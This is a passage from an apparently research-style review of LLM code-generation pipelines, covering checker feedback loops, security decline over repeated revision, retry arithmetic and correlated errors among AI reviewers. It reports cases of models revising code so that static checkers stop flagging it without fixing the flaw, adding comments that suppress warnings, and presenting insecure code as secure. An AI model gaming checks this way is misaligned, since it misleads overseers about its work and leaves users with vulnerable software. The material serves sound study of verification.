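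The third version works but is still vulnerable to the visitor's attack. A rule that looks for SQL text in f-strings (as in the first version), additions and format calls misses this code because it joins a list instead. Data-flow analysis could follow the table name through the join, but only if it treated the name as outside input, and nothing in this short function shows where the name comes from.

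A sound repair would check the table name against a list of permitted tables and then build the query as before. A pattern rule may well still flag that version, because the f-string is still there. A generator set to run until the warnings stop would then have to replace the sound repair, possibly with the third version.

Firouzi and Ghafari found a comparable case in GPT-4o's output. The model had revised a function that redirects visitors to another web page, adding a pattern meant to allow only addresses at example.com. An address beginning `example.com@evil.com` could still get through, and it would take the visitor to evil.com because browsers treat the part before the @ as a user name. GPT-4o often presented this code as secure, and neither checker flagged it. When the researchers mentioned "open redirect risks", the model found and fixed the remaining problems.

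A model can also suppress a warning instead of fixing the code. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes a repair agent that first decides whether a SonarQube warning is real. If it classifies the warning as false, it can add a comment that makes SonarQube ignore every warning on that line. Developers do the same with false positives, but if the model has misjudged the warning, the comment hides a real flaw from later SonarQube scans.

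### Why a clean result stops being evidence

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 programs, and flaws and alarms occur at the rates Firouzi and Ghafari found for CodeQL. About 390 programs are flawed, of which the checker flags 130 and misses 260. The generator then revises every flagged program until the checker raises no alarms. If it fixes all 130 flawed programs, 260 flawed programs remain. If half of those 130 revisions only hide the flaw from the checker, 325 remain. The checker passes all 1,000 programs in both cases.

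This is an interaction failure, because each part works as specified. The checker reports certain patterns, the generator revises code until there are no reports, and the merging program accepts code with no reports. Together they select for programs that trigger no reports, and a flawed program that triggers none passes as easily as a sound one. The feedback may still have made the code more secure, but the checker's final score can't show by how much.

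Lunghi and colleagues describe this kind of scoring as an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. The same pressure can act during training, before the pipeline runs. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) trains a model with a lower reward for code that triggers serious Bandit findings, and also uses Bandit as its main security measure. Such a model could learn which constructs Bandit recognises and avoid them from its first draft.

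### Three loops scored by their own checker

Dolcetti and colleagues tested an early version of such a loop on four open models, including Meta's Llama 3 70B. Each wrote a C program for each of 89 tasks, and Infer reported 44 vulnerabilities in the 356 programs. Each model then tried to repair all the reported programs, with up to six attempts. Infer both supplied the feedback and checked the repairs. The two best models removed 39 of the 44 reports.

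The researchers also checked Infer's reports by hand. Five of the 44 original reports were false. Across all four models, only one of the reports that remained after repair was real, so the models had removed almost every real problem that Infer could still report. But the researchers didn't check the programs that Infer cleared, so they would have missed any flaw that a revision had hidden from it.

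Blyth and colleagues built a loop that is closer to a production gate. It gives GPT-4o warnings from Bandit and from Pylint, a checker for style and programming errors, for up to ten rounds. The loop keeps a new version only if it scores at least as well as the old one. Security warnings count for more than style warnings, and a version that passes the tests ranks above one that fails them. On 470 Python tasks, the share of programs with a Bandit warning fell from about 44 per cent to between 13 and 15 per cent, depending on how many warnings the model received at once.

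Bandit provided both the security feedback and that final figure. The tests offer some protection against revisions that break the program, but only about 47 per cent of the final programs passed them. When the old and new versions both fail, the loop keeps the one with fewer or less serious warnings, so it can accept a broken revision just because Bandit finds less to report. About 5 per cent of revision rounds also added new security warnings.

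Blyth and colleagues acknowledge that static checkers miss real faults and raise false alarms, but defend their use because developers rely on them in practice to find and reduce quality problems. That is a good reason to use Bandit for feedback, but it doesn't show that Bandit's results remain reliable after a model has spent ten rounds revising code to pass its checks.

For *Improving LLM-Assisted Secure Code Generation through Retrieval-Augmented-Generation and Multi-Tool Feedback*, Sriram, Pandita and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of the three experiments, which combined feedback from a compiler, CodeQL and KLEE. KLEE performs symbolic execution, which means it runs a program on symbols instead of actual inputs and works out which inputs would lead down each path. If any tool reported a problem, the model received the message and tried again, up to three times.

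The system generated 3,242 short C and C++ programs using two small models. The share with a security error fell from 58.55 to 22.19 per cent for CodeLlama-7B and from 36.35 to 1.45 per cent for DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B. The study defines a security error as a critical CodeQL report, so CodeQL again supplied both the feedback and the score. KLEE doesn't provide an independent security score either, because it measured a separate class of errors and its results also went back to the model.

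Sriram and colleagues give no explicit reason for scoring the programs with CodeQL after using it for feedback. They concede that CodeQL's rules cover a finite set of patterns and that KLEE explores only some paths. They also do not say how they scored the security of programs that did not compile, and 28.72 per cent of CodeLlama's programs still failed to compile after the repairs.

The system's memory could spread the checkers' mistakes. The system stores programs that pass every check in a database and retrieves similar ones as examples for later tasks. If CodeQL and KLEE both miss a flaw, the flawed program enters the database as an example of secure code. The model may then copy the flaw into new programs, where the same tools are likely to miss it again.

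### Loops scored by other means

Lunghi and colleagues set out to avoid this circularity. Their program runs Semgrep after each line the model writes. When Semgrep flags a problem, the program deletes the flagged code and lets the model continue with a description of the problem. The Comment version puts this description in the code, while the Steering version puts it in the prompt with a recommended fix. Both versions used 0.9 to 1.9 times as many output tokens (the units of text a model produces) as unguided generation, while methods that repeatedly rewrite whole programs used up to 24.1 times as many.

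The researchers compared these with FDSP, an earlier method that uses checker reports to propose and refine several repairs. They ran FDSP with Bandit, its original checker, and with Semgrep. They based the final score on security tests for SecEvalPlus, live attacks for the web applications in BaxBench, and a language model judge for RiskyPy. They also scored the same programs with the checkers so that the two kinds of score can be compared.

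The table gives the results for RiskyPy. In each cell, the first number is the change in the share of programs that work and raise no alarm. The second is the change in the share that work and are secure according to the judge. Both are in percentage points relative to the unguided model.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDSP with Bandit | +27.4 / −4.1 | +43.8 / +13.7 | +27.9 / −4.1 |
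| FDSP with Semgrep | +28.8 / −4.1 | +48.4 / +9.1 | +29.7 / −4.6 |
| Comment | +24.7 / 0.0 | +12.3 / −6.8 | +28.8 / +0.5 |
| Steering | +21.9 / −2.7 | +47.0 / +11.9 | +25.1 / −4.1 |

All 12 improvements are statistically significant when scored by the checkers, but only two are when scored by the judge. Those two are Steering and FDSP with Bandit, both on DeepSeek's model. A team that scored its pipeline with the checkers would have reported large gains for the two Qwen models, even though their output had become no more useful and secure.

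The judge's verdicts are noisy. Two experts who labelled 50 of the programs agreed with each other on only 33, and the judge agreed with each of them on about 36. With just 73 tasks, the experiment could also have missed small improvements. That might explain a few of the non-significant results, but it can't easily account for gains of more than 20 points on one measure alongside losses on the other. DeepSeek's real gain also didn't depend entirely on a checker, since asking the model to criticise and revise its own work without one raised its score by 11.0 points.

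Some of the gap came from hidden or unrelated flaws. In 8.6 to 12.1 per cent of the RiskyPy cases in which an alarm had interrupted Steering, the final program worked and no longer triggered the alarm but was still insecure. These figures are upper limits on how often a repair removed the alarm without fixing the flaw behind it, because some of the programs had a second weakness unrelated to the alarm.

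False alarms also often led the models to break working code. The BaxBench tasks require a server to accept connections from other machines, and a Semgrep rule warns against the setting that allows this. The prompt told the models to follow a recommendation only if it did not conflict with the task, but they removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases.

The broken servers also distorted the attack results. With steering, the share of DeepSeek's applications that attackers could exploit fell from 32.1 to 22.2 per cent, but the share that worked also fell, from 65.9 to 48.0 per cent, and an attack cannot reach a server that accepts no outside connections. The share that both worked and withstood the attacks fell from 38.9 to 28.6 per cent. Even an independent security test can therefore give a useless program a good score unless the score also requires the program to work.

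Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, found a similar pattern when they re-examined PromSec, a method that revises prompts and code until Bandit finds no problems or the attempts run out. They became suspicious when PromSec's Bandit security score rose from 88 to 94 per cent after they added comments recommending insecure practices to the code it was repairing. On another benchmark, CodeQL rated 98.5 per cent of PromSec's output secure, Bandit 80.7 per cent and GPT-4o 20.6 per cent, but only 13.3 per cent passed the tests for both function and security.

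Most of that gap comes from broken code, since 60.0 per cent of the programs did not work. About a third of the working programs passed the security tests. The exact figures need some caution, because a stricter count, which required programs to pass every tool's checks as well as the tests, came out at 15.5 per cent. That is higher than the figure for the tests alone, which should be impossible. Feedback from Bandit can't explain the whole gap, because CodeQL also greatly overrated two other methods that don't revise code in a loop.

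CodeQL's score for PromSec is a reason not to use a second static checker as the independent judge. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) defends CodeQL as a scalable and reproducible proxy for security, and adds a benchmark that also uses SonarQube so that the results do not depend on one tool. Adding a second tool helps with one rule set's quirks, but less with flaws that leave no pattern either tool could detect, and different checkers often contain similar rules. Lunghi and colleagues found that Bandit and Semgrep share rules for the most common patterns in their benchmarks, and that the two tools' alarm rates on RiskyPy rose and fell together.

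Running the program gives a more independent check if the generator hasn't seen the test. Cheng (2026), in *Detect-Repair-Verify for Securing LLM-Generated Code*, built three versions of a web application with 26 security tests that initially fail. A repair counts only if the relevant security test then passes and all the functional tests still pass. Rewording a database query would not pass such a test if the attack still worked. But the model receives the failing test in its prompt, so it could write a patch that blocks that test's attack and leaves a close variant open. A pipeline can guard against this by hiding some security tests from the generator. Once it uses a failure on a hidden test to guide another revision, it needs a new test to judge the result.

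## Repeated revision: experiments in which security got worse or better

The loops described so far revise code to fix it. Automated pipelines also revise code to add features, speed it up or simplify it, and each revision can remove a protection that an earlier version had. Three experiments followed code through several rounds of revision, and security got worse in two of them and better in the third.

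### Ten rounds from a secure start

In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) began with ten pieces of security-critical code in C and Java, including a file handler, a password store and a function that builds database queries. Several static checkers and an expert review had found no vulnerabilities in them. GPT-4o then revised each piece ten times with no human involvement, starting each round from the previous version. The researchers did this separately with four kinds of prompt, which asked for faster code, new features, better security or just "better" code, producing 400 revised versions. The paper's "40 rounds" are ten rounds for each kind of prompt, so no code went through more than ten revisions.

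After each round, the researchers ran three static checkers (Clang Static Analyzer, CodeQL and SpotBugs) and reviewed the code by hand. They graded each vulnerability on CVSS, a standard severity scale. The prompts for the next round did not include these findings, so GPT-4o had to detect any mistakes itself.

| Prompt asked for | Vulnerabilities | Critical | Most common type |
|---|---|---|---|
| New features | 158 | 29 | Concurrency (30.4%) |
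| Faster code | 124 | 37 | Memory safety (42.7%) |
| "Better" code | 67 | 14 | Input validation (29.8%) |
| Better security | 38 | 7 | Cryptography (21.1%) |

Requests for speed led to the most critical vulnerabilities. In one chain, GPT-4o removed the bounds checks from a memory allocation function in the first round. By the seventh, it had written its own memory manager, which let the program use memory after releasing it. After a vague request for improvement in another chain, the model removed the placeholders from a database function in round two and built queries by joining strings in round four.

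Even with security-focused prompts, GPT-4o added vulnerabilities, sometimes by replacing standard cryptographic library calls with its own code or by choosing ciphers that experts now consider insecure. About 27 per cent of the security-focused rounds reduced the number of vulnerabilities, and most of these reductions came in the first three rounds.

The paper's best-known result is a 37.6 per cent increase in critical vulnerabilities after five rounds. This figure appears only in the abstract, and readers cannot check it because the paper doesn't give critical vulnerabilities by round. The starting code had no known vulnerabilities, so the figure cannot be an increase over that code. The body of the paper gives better evidence that vulnerabilities increased with repeated revision. The average number per version rose from 2.1 in the first rounds to 4.7 in rounds three to seven and 6.2 in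 rounds eight to ten.

The 400 versions all descend from ten originals, and a flaw added in round two can remain in round ten, so they provide much less independent evidence than 400 unrelated programs would. New features also add code, which leaves more room for flaws. Shukla and colleagues did not compare these chains with human developers making the same changes, or with GPT-4o writing the full-featured version in one attempt. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of repeated revision from the effect of what the prompts asked for.

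### Decline that a static checker does not report

In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (March 2026), Chen, Bian and colleagues ran a larger experiment. They wrote 24 programs in Python and Java, each with its own defences and tests, and had models revise them for ten rounds using the same four kinds of request. After GPT-4o's ten rounds, Semgrep reported more vulnerabilities than at the start in 43.7 per cent of 96 chains. The share was 52.8 per cent for new features, 44.5 for vague requests, 38.2 for performance and 28.6 for security. Each kind of request should have had the same number of chains, so these four figures should average 43.7 per cent. They average 41.0, so they are best read as approximate.

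The researchers then tested GPT-5-Nano, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3, this time counting only Semgrep's critical and high-severity reports. These increased in 10.5, 6.2 and 4.2 per cent of chains respectively. Claude Opus 4.5 also did a semantic review, reading the code for its meaning instead of matching it against fixed rules. By its count, problems increased in 42.5, 52.5 and 46.9 per cent of chains.

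The semantic review figures count reliability problems, such as unfinished methods and incompatible interfaces, many of which have little to do with security, so this gap does not mean that Semgrep missed most of the decline in security. The figures are also inconsistent. Claude Sonnet 4.5's overall rate of 52.5 per cent is lower than its rates for both Java (62.5) and Python (58.1), which is impossible if the overall figure combines the two.

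Chen and colleagues measured security more directly in a separate comparison of safeguards added to the loop, using only GPT-5-Nano. They had Claude Opus 4.5 look for latent security decline, in which a revision weakens a defence without triggering Semgrep's rules.

| Safeguard | Chains with more serious Semgrep reports (%) | Chains with latent security decline (%) | Lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|
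| None | 11.5 | 12.5 | 71,998 |
| Security advice in the prompt | 9.4 | 10.4 | 54,263 |
| Self-criticism | 11.5 | 10.4 | 91,086 |
| Semgrep as a gate | 0.0 | 20.8 | 71,348 |
| Tests as a gate | 10.4 | 22.9 | 40,977 |
| Tests and Semgrep as gates | 0.0 | 12.5 | 39,590 |
| SCAFFOLD-CEGIS | 0.0 | 2.1 | 58,216 |

The Semgrep gate rejected any revision that added to Semgrep's reports, so its score of zero in the first column was guaranteed. But latent decline was more common with the gate than with no safeguard. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model treats a passed scan as proof of safety and then attempts larger changes. Their data give this little support, because the model changed slightly fewer lines with the gate than without it. The percentages fit 96 chains per safeguard, which would mean latent decline in 20 chains with the gate and 12 without. Chance could easily produce that difference,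 so it is safer to conclude only that the gate did not reduce latent decline.

Chen and colleagues describe three cases that the gate missed because no Semgrep rule matched them. When asked to simplify some code, the model deleted a function that validated user input. When asked to improve performance, it replaced specific error handling with a block that silently ignored every error. When asked for an administrator shortcut, it added a route around the permission check. The first case is less severe than the third, because the database queries still used placeholders, which block SQL injection without the deleted function. The third could give an outsider administrator powers.

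### How SCAFFOLD-CEGIS protects existing defences

The remedy keeps a list of the code's defences and rejects revisions that remove them. Its name refers to counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, a method in which a formal verifier finds an input that breaks a candidate program and the generator has to produce a new candidate that handles it. SCAFFOLD-CEGIS replaces the formal verifier with tests, Semgrep and the list of defences, so it cannot prove that a program is secure. Each round has four steps:

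1. One agent searches the code for defences and records them as "anchors". It looks for functions with names such as "validate" or "sanitize", and traces back from risky operations, such as database queries and file access, to find the checks that protect them. It also records patterns such as query placeholders, and general rules for the type of task.
2. A second agent writes the requested revision. Its prompt includes the anchors and the lessons from earlier failures.
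3. A third agent accepts the revision only if the tests pass, Semgrep reports no additional serious vulnerabilities, the change stays within a line limit and the essential anchors are still present.
4. If the third agent rejects the revision, a fourth turns the failure into advice, such as "avoid deleting functions whose names contain validate", and the second agent tries again. When the retries run out, the system keeps the previous version.

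In the download endpoint described earlier, an anchor could record the check that the final path is inside the shared folder. The system would then reject a "simplification" that removed the check. But anchors preserve whatever defences the code already has, so if the code only deleted "../" from the file name, the system might protect that inadequate filter.

Latent decline fell from 12.5 to 2.1 per cent of chains, a drop unlikely to be due to chance. Some of the improvement may have come from revisions that were never applied and so could not weaken the code. The system completed 77.14 per cent of the requested revisions, while the loop without safeguards completed all of them.

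Chen and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. The lessons from failures raised the success rate of retries from 23.19 to 52.71 per cent. They did not report latent decline for these partial versions, so the effect of the anchors alone is unknown. The closest comparison is the loop gated by tests and Semgrep, where latent decline was 12.5 per cent. All these figures depend on Claude Opus 4.5's judgement. The researchers confirmed the three published cases by hand but did not check the model's findings as a whole.

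### Three rounds of repair

The experiment in which security improved used Reflexion, the self-criticism method that INDICT's researchers had also tested. In *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion*, Datta, Aljohani and Do (2025) gave 1,404 programming tasks in eight languages to five open models with 8 to 34 billion parameters. They scanned each program with the Insecure Code Detector, a static checker from the CyberSecEval benchmark. Each model then revised its programs three times. In each round it received the task, its earlier attempts and the detector's findings, with an instruction to remove unsafe practices, keep the intended function and prefer small, targeted changes.

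The average share of programs the detector rated secure rose from 70.74 per cent to 76.74 after one round, 78.40 after two and 79.43 after three. Qwen2.5-Coder gained the most, from 72.86 to 84.47 per cent, and OpenCoder the least, from 68.30 to 72.51. Datta and colleagues also counted regressions, programs that went from secure to insecure. These reached about 1 to 2 per cent in the later rounds, when there were also fewer repairs. The researchers recommend one round by default, with further rounds only for programs the detector still flags.

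The same detector supplied the feedback and the final score, so some of the gain may come from revisions that left flaws in place but kept the detector from finding them. The researchers did not test whether the revised programs worked. They also counted incomplete programs as insecure, so a model could raise its score just by completing a program.

### Why the results differ

Shukla and colleagues started with code that had no known vulnerabilities, so security could only stay the same or get worse, whereas Datta and colleagues started with first drafts, 29 per cent of which counted as insecure, so it could also improve. The same revision loop could therefore make security worse in one experiment and better in the other. Suppose each round repairs 20 per cent of flawed programs and breaks 5 per cent of sound ones. If all 100 programs are sound at the start, five are flawed after one round.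 If 30 are flawed at the start, the first round repairs six and breaks three or four, so security improves. With enough rounds, both groups end up with about 20 flawed programs.

The prompts also differed. Datta and colleagues asked for small repairs, while the prompts in most of the other chains asked for something other than security. In both experiments that found a decline, security worsened most after requests for new features and least after requests for better security.

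*Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (Rawal, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of repetition. It compared a single request with a series of three requests meant to produce the same final program, and ran the same functional and security tests on both. With a single request, 51.4 per cent of GPT-5's programs were correct and secure. With three requests, the share fell to 34.9 per cent when they added functions step by step, 40.0 when they changed earlier instructions and 44.3 when they reorganised the code. Most of the loss came from programs that no longer worked. The share that worked but were insecure rose only from 10.9 to 11.9 per cent when the requests added functions.

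The loops also differed in their feedback. Datta and colleagues told the models which weakness the detector had found, whereas Shukla and colleagues gave GPT-4o only the code and a general request. A model's own criticism is less dependable. In Lunghi and colleagues' experiment, self-criticism helped DeepSeek's model but lowered Qwen2.5-72B's share of working, secure programs on RiskyPy by 9.1 points, because many of Qwen's programs stopped working. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) found that repairs can also introduce different flaws.

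The experiments measured security differently. Shukla and colleagues counted every vulnerability, including those found by hand, while Datta and colleagues recorded only whether the detector flagged a program. A program that goes from one flaw to four gets worse on the first measure and stays the same on the second.

*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) shows how much the results for a recent model, Claude Opus 5.5, depend on how they are measured. One method revised code using reports from Bandit and two other checkers, and kept a revision only if it passed the example tests and reduced the number of reports. Another generated four separate drafts and picked the best using the same kinds of information. The first column of figures below comes from a static checker that also takes in Bandit's reports, and the other two come from running functional and security tests on different sets of tasks.

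| Method | Programs with a reported security issue (%) | Working and secure on CWEval (%) | Working and secure on BaxBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single draft | 42.67 | 74.85 | 58.54 |
| Self-criticism | 38.09 | 71.67 | 59.46 |
| Checker feedback | 13.79 | 79.89 | 61.53 |
| Best of four drafts | 31.23 | 78.17 | 60.50 |

Checker feedback cut the share of programs with reported issues by about two thirds, but test scores rose by only 3 to 5 points. Picking the best of four drafts achieved about two thirds of those gains without any revision. Small differences on these tests deserve caution because the best-draft method's score on CWEval fell to 74.43 per cent with eight drafts and then rose to 86.29 per cent with sixteen.

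The evidence suggests that one or two rounds of repair with specific feedback usually help, though by less than the checker's score indicates. It also suggests that long chains of general improvements are risky without a separate security check. The exact rates of decline probably don't apply to current models. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) found that the newest models in every family it studied write more secure, working code than the first ones did.

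### The arithmetic of retrying

Many pipelines do not stop after a fixed number of rounds but keep trying until the gate accepts something. Suppose every attempt is faulty and the gate's miss rate is q. The gate then blocks a single attempt with probability 1 − q. If it judges each attempt independently, it blocks k attempts in a row with probability (1 − q)^k. The chance that at least one faulty attempt gets through is:

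```
1 − (1 − q)^k
```

If the gate misses 10 per cent of flawed attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 10 per cent for one such attempt, 41 per cent for five and 65 per cent for ten. To keep that chance at 10 per cent over ten flawed attempts, the gate would need a miss rate of about 1 per cent.

In practice some attempts are sound, and the pipeline stops when the gate accepts any attempt. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives a formula for this case. Suppose the gate accepts every sound attempt and 10 per cent of faulty ones. If half of all attempts are sound, the chance of accepting a faulty one within ten tries is about 9 per cent. If only one attempt in ten is sound, the chance is about 42 per cent. Retrying is therefore most dangerous on tasks for which the generator rarely produces a sound attempt.

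In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) accepted programs that passed a benchmark's original tests, then used a much larger set of tests to find out which of them were wrong. The share of wrong programs among those accepted rose with the number of attempts, because models solved the easy tasks quickly and most of the later attempts went to hard ones. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that comparison. With higher penalties, it was sometimes best to make no attempts.

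A gate's verdicts are rarely independent either. A static checker may miss the same flaw in every new attempt. Suppose a gate misses half of the faulty attempts on one task in five and none on the rest. Its average miss rate is still 10 per cent, but the chance that at least one of ten faulty attempts gets through is about 20 per cent, compared with 65 per cent if the verdicts were independent. Language models can also miss the same errors as each other. Iyengar found that at least six of eight models accepted a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems.

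Feedback can also raise the risk. If the generator receives the reason for each rejection, it may write sound code, or it may produce a flaw that the gate is less likely to catch. In the second case, the gate's miss rate q rises with each attempt, and a calculation based on the first attempt's rate underestimates the risk.

The miss rate also depends on the generator. Iyengar reports that a fixed set of tests passed 1.5 per cent of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31 per cent of those written by GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues found that passing programs were more often wrong when a weaker model wrote them. Both can be true, because a stronger model writes fewer wrong programs but those are harder to catch. A team that changes its generator should therefore measure the gate's miss rate again.

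Rerunning a gate until unchanged code passes also lets flaws through, as the earlier example of repeated scans showed, although a rerun is reasonable after an outside fault such as a network failure. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends recording every attempt and the versions of the code and the checker. An auditor can then tell whether a change passed on the first try or the tenth.

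## Whether one model catches another model's mistakes

Instead of running the same gate again, a pipeline can add a different one, such as a critic from another company. The second gate helps only if it catches faults that the first one misses. Suppose one gate misses a share *a* of faulty changes and the other misses a share *b*. The correlation *r* between their misses is 0 if a miss by one gate gives no clue about the other, and 1 if both gates miss exactly the same changes. The share that gets past both is:

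```
ab + r√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))
```

The first term, *ab*, is the share that would get through if the gates erred independently. The second term follows from the definition of correlation, which is the excess over *ab* divided by the product of the two standard deviations, √(a(1 − a)) and √(b(1 − b)).

In a hypothetical set of 300 faulty changes, a critic misses 40 per cent and a static checker misses 50 per cent. If their misses are uncorrelated (r = 0), 60 changes get past both. If r = 0.5, about 97 do. The static checker then misses 81 per cent of the faulty changes that the critic has passed, although it misses only 50 per cent overall. At worst, all 120 changes that the critic misses also get past the static checker, which then adds nothing. This happens when r is about 0.82, its maximum here, because r cannot reach 1 when the two gates have different miss rates. If the gates have complementary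 strengths, r can be negative, and fewer than 60 changes get past both.

### Programs that fail together

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the system uses the majority's output. This should be very reliable if the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and the researchers then ran all 27 on a million more.

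Six of the programs never failed, and 23 gave the right output on more than 99.9 per cent of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as their individual failure rates would predict if they failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. The students had been told not to discuss the work, and the common faults the researchers first analysed all involved programs from both universities. In one case, more than one student had checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, forgetting that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a straight line.

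Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, but not that it was useless, and they cautioned that their result came from a single problem. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers accused these critics of misdescribing it.

One explanation that Knight and Leveson considered is that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone. Critics' misses can therefore be correlated even when the models have nothing in common. Suppose half of all faults are easy and each of two critics misses 10 per cent of them, while the other half are hard and each critic misses 80 per cent. Within each half, the critics err independently. Each critic misses 45 per cent of faults overall, so if their misses were independent overall, about 20 per cent of faults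 would get past both. In fact 32.5 per cent do, and the correlation between their misses (r) is about 0.5. Changing the vendor of one critic would help here only if the new critic found different faults hard.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the same kind of entry test. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. They also calculated r for pairs of programs from their pass and fail records, which is possible only when both programs fail at least once. Of the 158 such pairs from different agents, 87 had an r of exactly 1.

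The most common mistake was again geometric. The task was to determine whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many programs calculated the circle through all three points. If the points are almost in a line, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that can contain them.

Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But more than half of the single-program average came from one bad program, which failed 10,469 times and which two better programs could outvote. Voting helped much less with the shared mistake, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs. None of the accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed, so any one of them would have done at least as well as a vote, although a team could not have known that in advance.

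In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 contest problems. If one program fails 20 of 100 tests and another fails 30, independence predicts that they share 20 × 30 / 100 = 6 failures. Real pairs shared far more, especially when the same model had written both. A majority vote among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88 to 91 per cent, less than half of the gain that independence would have allowed. When one model wrote all the programs in a group, the vote achieved less than 0.3 of that possible gain. The choice of model mattered much more than the programming language or the style of prompt. If the same holds for critics, giving two copies of one model different instructions, as INDICT did, is a weak way to make their errors differ.

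Large models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes outside programming. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered wrongly, they picked the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent for random choices. On another, they did so 42 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent for random choices. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they had different makers and architectures.

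Kim and colleagues then used one model as a judge, marking other models' answers against its own. The judge overrated models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same error. A critic could accept faulty code for the same reason. The 60 per cent figure measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It is not a value of r, which depends on how often both are wrong. Answering exam questions is also a different task from reviewing code.

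### Experiments with a second reviewer

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, measured the overlap between reviewers directly. The experiment used 30 artifacts: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them and then planted five errors in each, including false statements, internal contradictions and missing functions. Song compared ten ways of reviewing the artifacts across 900 sessions, some using Claude again and some using GPT-5.4 or two Gemini models.

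In the main comparison, pipelines with two reviews by Claude, each in a fresh session, found 42.7 per cent of the planted errors. Pipelines with one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7 per cent. The difference is statistically significant, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 7 to 22 percentage points.

In the mixed pair, Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Both found 35 of the same errors, and both missed 65. If their misses were independent, both would have missed about 54, and the formula gives an r of about 0.31. The two models therefore missed partly different errors, but their misses were not independent.

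A team that does not know how many errors exist could easily underestimate how many its two reviewers missed. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting the animals that appear in both. Here, one reviewer found 56 errors and the other found 64, with 35 found by both. The same method, which assumes the samples are independent, would estimate 56 × 64 / 35, or about 102 errors in total. Since the reviewers found 85 different errors, the team would expect 17 to remain, but 65 actually did.

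GPT-5.4's advantage may have come from being a better reviewer rather than from being a different model. On the artifacts for which Song could make the comparison, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that chance could explain. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different but weaker model, found 20 per cent of the errors in an average session with the original request in its prompt, fewer than the 27 per cent that Claude found in a fresh session without the request.

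Several details make the result less certain. The artifacts were in Korean, and a program matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors partly by comparing keywords. In the run used for the main comparison, 20 of Claude's 30 reviews were in English, so the program may have missed some correct findings. The number of errors Claude found varied from 29 to 56 between runs, though every mixed pair did better than every pair of Claude reviews. Song could not check the records of Claude's reviews against raw output, and the records for the other models list only the model version requested, not the one that produced the review.

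For a programming pipeline, the results on code matter most. On the ten pieces of code, the generator's own model, Claude, reviewing in a fresh session, had the best combined score for finding planted errors and avoiding false alarms. The outside models did better on tutorials. Tests with planted errors may overstate how well a model reviews its own work. Claude inserted these errors on purpose, whereas the most worrying errors in a real pipeline are those the generator makes because it does not recognise them as errors.

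In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied errors that models make naturally. They gave 116 medium and hard contest problems to Claude Opus 4.7 and to GPT-5.5 running in Codex, then had each model review its own drafts and the other's. The reviewer received the problem and the draft, could not run code, and had to return a final program, which the researchers checked with hidden tests.

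| Writer | Reviewer | Problems solved (%) | Failed drafts fixed | Working drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | None | 91.4 | – | – |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude | Codex | 82.8 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |
| Codex | None | 71.6 | – | – |
| Codex | Codex | 84.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| Codex | Claude | 89.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |

Claude fixed more of Codex's failed drafts than Codex did, though Codex fixed most of them itself. Both models fixed three of ten of Claude's failed drafts, so an outside reviewer had no advantage there. The main difference was that Codex broke 13 of Claude's working programs, in one case by replacing a correct method with one that failed the hidden tests.

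As in Song's experiment, the more capable model was also the better reviewer, so the results don't show whether the benefit came from using a different model or a stronger one. Claude alone solved more problems than Codex with Claude as its reviewer, and cost about half as much. Some of the damage from review may come from the instructions, which made the reviewer write a program every time. Xiang and colleagues suggest first asking the reviewer whether the draft needs changing. They measured correctness on short programs, not security, and a reviewer in practice could often run tests.

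### Checking code against itself

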